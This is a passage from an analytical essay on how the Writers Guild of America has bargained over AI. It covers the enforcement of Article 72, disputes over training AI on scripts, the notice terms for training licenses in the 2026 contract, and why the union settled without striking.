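Kinder first wants labor law to make it easier to form a union. Because federal bills have stalled in the Senate, she hopes states will act sooner. But federal law prevents states from rewriting the rules of collective bargaining for most private employers. The Roosevelt Institute's November 2026 brief, *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, proposes that Congress lift this restriction for bargaining with several employers at once over AI. That would help states try the AI-specific sectoral bargaining Kinder suggests.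 States already have more freedom to set minimum standards. Kinder and colleagues cite California's Fast Food Council, where industry and labor representatives set standards for fast-food work.

Kinder also recommends works councils, which are common in Germany and Scandinavia. Employees elect representatives who have a say in how their company introduces technology, so workers can have some influence without a strike. Kinder acknowledges that works councils would require legal changes in the US and that some unions would oppose them.

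Her last proposal, voluntary codes of conduct for employers, would need no new law, but it is the weakest because workers usually can't enforce a code. In 2024 Kinder and colleagues found that no standard yet existed for how a responsible employer should introduce generative AI. They made developing one a priority, along with stronger worker voice and public policy.

Kinder continued to promote worker voice after that report. In Brookings' *How workers can shape the use of generative AI in the workplace*, she interviewed Christy Hoffman, head of the international union federation UNI Global Union. Kinder said that people constantly hear about AI and jobs from technology executives, investors and economists, and that she wanted to discuss what AI means for workers.

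*Getting to all-of-the-above*, the June 2026 Brookings framework by a co-author of Kinder's 2024 report, treats collective bargaining as one of many possible responses, alongside retraining, a stronger safety net and wider ownership of AI companies. It also gives more attention to state laws that slow automation. In 2025, for example, Illinois banned using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. The laws already in force mainly cover health care, education and creative work, according to Brookings, so they offer little to call-center workers, paralegals or programmers.

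## Keeping the terms in force: enforcement and the 2026 renewal

A union that wins terms like the writers' still has to check whether the employer is following them. That is hard with AI text because a writer who receives a draft often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote it. Article 72 therefore depends on studios disclosing their use of AI and on writers reporting what they see.

### What happens if a studio breaks the rules

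Suppose a studio gives a screenwriter an AI-generated screenplay in 2026, claims that a person wrote it, and pays the minimum for a rewrite. A writer who suspected this would start by telling the union. The WGA asks members to contact its research and public policy department if a company asks them to use AI or gives them AI-generated material. Members can also write to an AI Advisory Committee, which the board of the union's West branch set up to follow writers' experiences with AI.

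The union could then use its legal right to information to ask the studio who wrote the draft and with what tools. If the answers confirmed the writer's suspicion, the union could file a grievance, a formal claim that the company broke the contract. If the two sides didn't settle, an arbitrator would decide the case. Normally only the union and the company are parties to the case, so the writer depends on the union to pursue it. For a high-budget film, the union would seek at least $80,747, the difference between the rewrite fee and the minimum that Article 72 requires.

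On April 4, the WGA and the AMPTP agreed on a memorandum that makes small changes to this process (WGA, 2026). The union can now start a grievance by email, and the Los Angeles arbitrator lists have five new names. One new provision, a notice to producers about who may request rewrites, is exempt from grievance and arbitration. The new AI terms have no such exemption, so the union could presumably take a breach of them to an arbitrator.

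No grievance or arbitration award under Article 72 appears to be public. Written By, the union's magazine, reported in 2025 that the union had met with every major studio and had seen no evidence that they were generating scripts or assigning AI material to writers. The union would have had good reason to publicize a violation, so open breaches were probably rare. But the union might not detect a studio's hidden use of AI, and the two sides can settle grievances privately. Without public rulings, it is unclear how an arbitrator would read the vaguer parts of Article 72, such as the promise not to publish AI text to evade the rules.

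The union has publicly objected to one use of AI, transcribing pitch meetings. It tells writers to refuse transcription because a transcript gives the company written material for free.

The contract for Politico's journalists requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining over AI. When their union tested those terms, it won one of the first major US arbitration rulings on AI in journalism, Talking Biz News reports. A notice deadline is easier to enforce than a rule about who wrote a draft, because the union only has to show when the employer introduced the tool and when it gave notice.

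### The dispute over training

The 2023 contract did not settle whether anyone may train AI on writers' scripts. John Rogers, a union negotiator who now co-chairs the AI Advisory Committee, told LAist in 2023 that the union would respond to any attempt with everything copyright law allowed. But studios usually own the copyright in scripts, so the union has to persuade them to act.

In December 2024, the Writers Guild of America wrote to the heads of seven studios, demanding that they sue any company that had trained AI on guild members' work. The letter followed a report in *The Atlantic* on a dataset of film and television subtitles that Meta, Anthropic and others had used to train AI. The dataset covered every Best Picture winner from 1950 to 2016, according to TheWrap's *WGA Calls on Studios to Take ‘Immediate Legal Action’ on AI Companies*.

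The letter, which Brody reprints in *Once More into the Breech*, relies on Article 50 of the MBA, under which studios hold "in trust" certain rights that belong to writers of original works. The union argues that writers with separated rights in television kept the right to use their work for AI training, so studios have a duty to protect that right. An arbitrator might not agree, and the argument does not help writers without separated rights. The studios declined to comment or did not respond, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild demands studios stop tech companies from training AI* (2024).

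By December 2025 Disney was suing the image generator Midjourney and had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter. It is unclear whether the union's letter had anything to do with either action.

The union has also filed briefs in other parties' lawsuits. These cases concern fair use, which permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's permission. In November 2025 the union supported a federal court's ruling against Ross Intelligence that training on copyrighted material without consent was not fair use. In October 2026 it joined two briefs supporting *The New York Times* against Microsoft and OpenAI. The law is still unsettled. Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar at Emory University, told Roytburg (2025), in *OpenAI and Disney just ended the ‘war’ between AI and Hollywood*, that two rulings involving Anthropic and Meta had strengthened the AI companies' side.

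Even if the copyright owners win, writers may not benefit. If AI companies need a license to train on scripts, they will pay the studios, and writers will get a share only if their contract gives them one.

A market for such licenses seemed to be starting on December 11, 2025, when Disney announced a three-year agreement with OpenAI. The agreement would let users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, make short videos with more than 200 Disney characters. Disney would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares. In *WGA on Disney-Sora Licensing Deal* (2025), WGA East complained that Disney seemed to be approving the theft of writers' work. The union promised to question Disney about the terms.

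Disney's deal with OpenAI was probably not a training license. Disney maintained that OpenAI could not train its models on Disney property, according to Bleeding Cool's *Disney/OpenAI Deal*. Sag thinks AI companies make these deals for permission to produce images that would otherwise infringe copyright.

On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, and its partnership with Disney ended too, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Cartoon Brew reported that the companies had never finalized the agreement and that no money had changed hands. The writers and studios were negotiating a new contract at the time.

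### What the 2026 contract says about training

Licensing scripts for training was the union's main concern about AI in those talks. The studios refused to set any payment for writers. They argued that none of them was about to make a licensing deal, according to people with knowledge of the talks cited in TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*. The end of the Disney partnership helped the studios make this argument.

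The union got a right to be notified instead. The 2026 memorandum keeps the twice-yearly meetings in paragraph G of Article 72 and adds a second part, which requires a company to notify the union in writing if it grants a license that meets all of these conditions:

1. The license covers the use of literary material written under the MBA.
2. The company grants it to a "non-affiliated third party".
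3. It provides for compensation to be paid to the company.
4. Its purpose is to train a generative AI system that is public-facing and commercially available.
5. The training is meant to let the system create new outputs.

The union may then ask for a meeting about the license, "including remuneration, if any", subject to confidentiality agreements. The company has to attend, but paragraph G does not require it to pay writers or change the license. The notice also has no deadline. Because a company must give notice when it "grants" a license, the union might not hear about a deal until after it is signed.

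If a studio sold OpenAI the right to train ChatGPT on its scripts, it would have to notify the union. But the rule covers only licenses to unaffiliated companies, so it does not cover many other arrangements. A studio that trained its own model on its scripts would not be licensing them to anyone. Amazon owns a studio and also develops AI, so a license between those two businesses would not count. And when a technology company trains on scripts without permission, there is no license to report.

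A 2024 deal shows another gap in the notice requirement. The Los Angeles Times reported that the studio Lionsgate arranged for the AI company Runway to build it a model for behind-the-scenes work such as storyboarding. A similar deal today would probably not require notice, even if the studio supplied scripts for training, because a model built for one studio's private use is not public-facing. The Disney deal probably would not have required notice either, since it licensed characters for users' videos.

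The gap for in-house models is the most serious because writers feared from the start that a studio would train a model on its own series. The union can ask about such a model at its regular meetings with the studio, but the studio doesn't have to volunteer that the model exists.

As in 2023, the union's summary describes broader terms than the contract contains. The WGA says the new terms cover scripts and "the produced projects based on those scripts", while the memorandum refers only to literary material. A studio that licensed finished episodes without the scripts could argue that it owed no notice. The union could reply that the episodes contain the writers' dialogue, but it says in its own summary that the memorandum controls if the two differ.

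### Why the union settled without a strike

The two sides agreed after only three weeks, and the union did not strike. The union's most urgent problem was health insurance. Studios pay into its health fund in proportion to writers' earnings, so the fund receives less when fewer writers are working. The fund's in-network costs had also risen 13% a year since 2019. TheWrap reported that the fund had lost $122 million of its reserves in two years.

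The studios offered a large increase in their health fund contributions at the start of the talks. Under the final deal, their contribution rises from 13% of writers' covered earnings to 16.25%, and then to 16.75% in the second year. The union expects the fund to receive at least $321 million more over the life of the contract, including $280 million in new money from the companies. Writers without dependents will pay a monthly premium for the first time, and the annual earnings needed to qualify for coverage will rise from $46,759 to $53,773 in July 2027. The new threshold will be harder to reach for writers who find only short jobs, and Kinder's interviewees feared that AI would leave writers with that kind of work.

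In return, the studios got a contract that lasts four years, until May 1, 2030. They had wanted five, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract*. WGA East explains in its *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* that the union accepted the longer term to get the money for the health fund.

Work was scarce, but there is little sign that AI caused the shortage. TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood’s Labor Talks* reports that 1,319 television writing jobs covered by the union disappeared from 2023 to 2024. Studios had been approving fewer shows and films since the strikes, and the union was still reporting in 2025 that it had found no AI-written scripts. The losses therefore don't show that Article 72 failed or that it saved jobs, since a rule about how studios pay writers cannot make studios order more shows.

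Mergers could eliminate more jobs. In July 2026 the union sued Paramount over its $111 billion merger with Warner Bros. Discovery, warning of lower pay and fewer openings (Bode, 2026, *Writers Guild Of America Also Sues Paramount, Citing Looming Merger Layoff Bloodbath*). A dozen state attorneys general settled with Paramount in September (Brett, 2026, *Writers Guild of America admit Attorneys General Left Them Out to Dry*). Any resulting layoffs would also have a cause other than AI, although a company under pressure to cut costs may be more tempted to use AI.

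Some of the contract's other gains could protect writers from AI without mentioning it. Since 2023, studios have had to employ two writers besides the showrunner during the filming of certain series, but only if the writers' room closed before production began. From January 2027, the requirement will also apply to new seasons of pay-television and high-budget streaming series whose rooms overlap with production by up to three weeks. Studios cannot use AI to cut these jobs. However, the union's summary lists no change to the number of weeks guaranteed in the writers' room itself.

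The contract also sets a minimum fee for a page-one rewrite, in which a writer replaces all or nearly all of an existing screenplay. The fee is $57,500 for a high-budget film, about 25% more than for an ordinary rewrite, and $31,500 for a low-budget one. A studio should not be able to pay only this fee to have a writer replace an AI script, because the definition requires an "assigned screenplay" and an AI text is not one. The studio would still owe the writer the full minimum for a first writer.

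The WGA (2026) announced that members had approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90.38%. Broadcast put the membership at more than 11,000, so well under half of the members voted. In 2023, just after the strike, 8,525 members voted and only 90 opposed the deal. The lower turnout may simply reflect a calmer negotiation, but about five times as many members voted against the contract.

### Did the union waste three years?

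According to TheWrap, the union decided before the talks that its 2023 protections needed little change, even though AI had advanced greatly. TheWrap agreed, calling them "watertight". In a scathing piece for The Ankler, *The WGA Had Three Years to Think About AI. They Didn’t*, Richard Rushfield argued that the union had put off the problem in 2023, had three years to work out what it needed, and then put it off again.

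Rushfield is too hard on the 2023 contract, which set concrete rules on pay and credit. Those rules don't depend on how good AI is, since a studio owes the same minimum for reworking an excellent AI draft as for a bad one. But the contract isn't "watertight" either. It allows a studio to hire fewer writers for less time, or to film an AI screenplay without hiring a writer. These gaps matter more as AI improves. In early 2024 a studio still had to hire somebody to fix an AI script, but models are now far more capable, and the contract has more than three years left.

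Kinder's advice to act early worked for pay and credit, where the union won rules before studios had started using AI to write, but it has not worked for AI training. The studios argued in 2023 that it was too early to write rules on AI, and in 2026 that no licensing deals were imminent. A union that acts early will often meet such arguments, and it needs enough bargaining power to insist on rules anyway. The writers went on strike in 2023, but in 2026 they had less work and a health fund to rescue, and they added a year to the contract in exchange for money for the fund. If a market for training licenses develops before 2030, the union will probably have to negotiate over it without being able to threaten a strike.

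The union has also followed Kinder's advice to keep talking with the companies between contracts, though apparently less often than it could. The contract allows meetings twice a year, but WGA East wrote in December 2025 that the union had met the companies annually. Confidentiality agreements make it hard for members to judge what these meetings achieve, and the union has not published what Disney told it about the OpenAI deal.

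Other unions could ask for more than meetings. The Politico journalists' contract requires their employer to give notice and bargain over AI. TheWrap expected that the actors would need a way to update their AI terms during any contract longer than three years. A union that agrees to a long contract could specify which events would reopen AI negotiations, such as an employer's first training license or its first in-house model.
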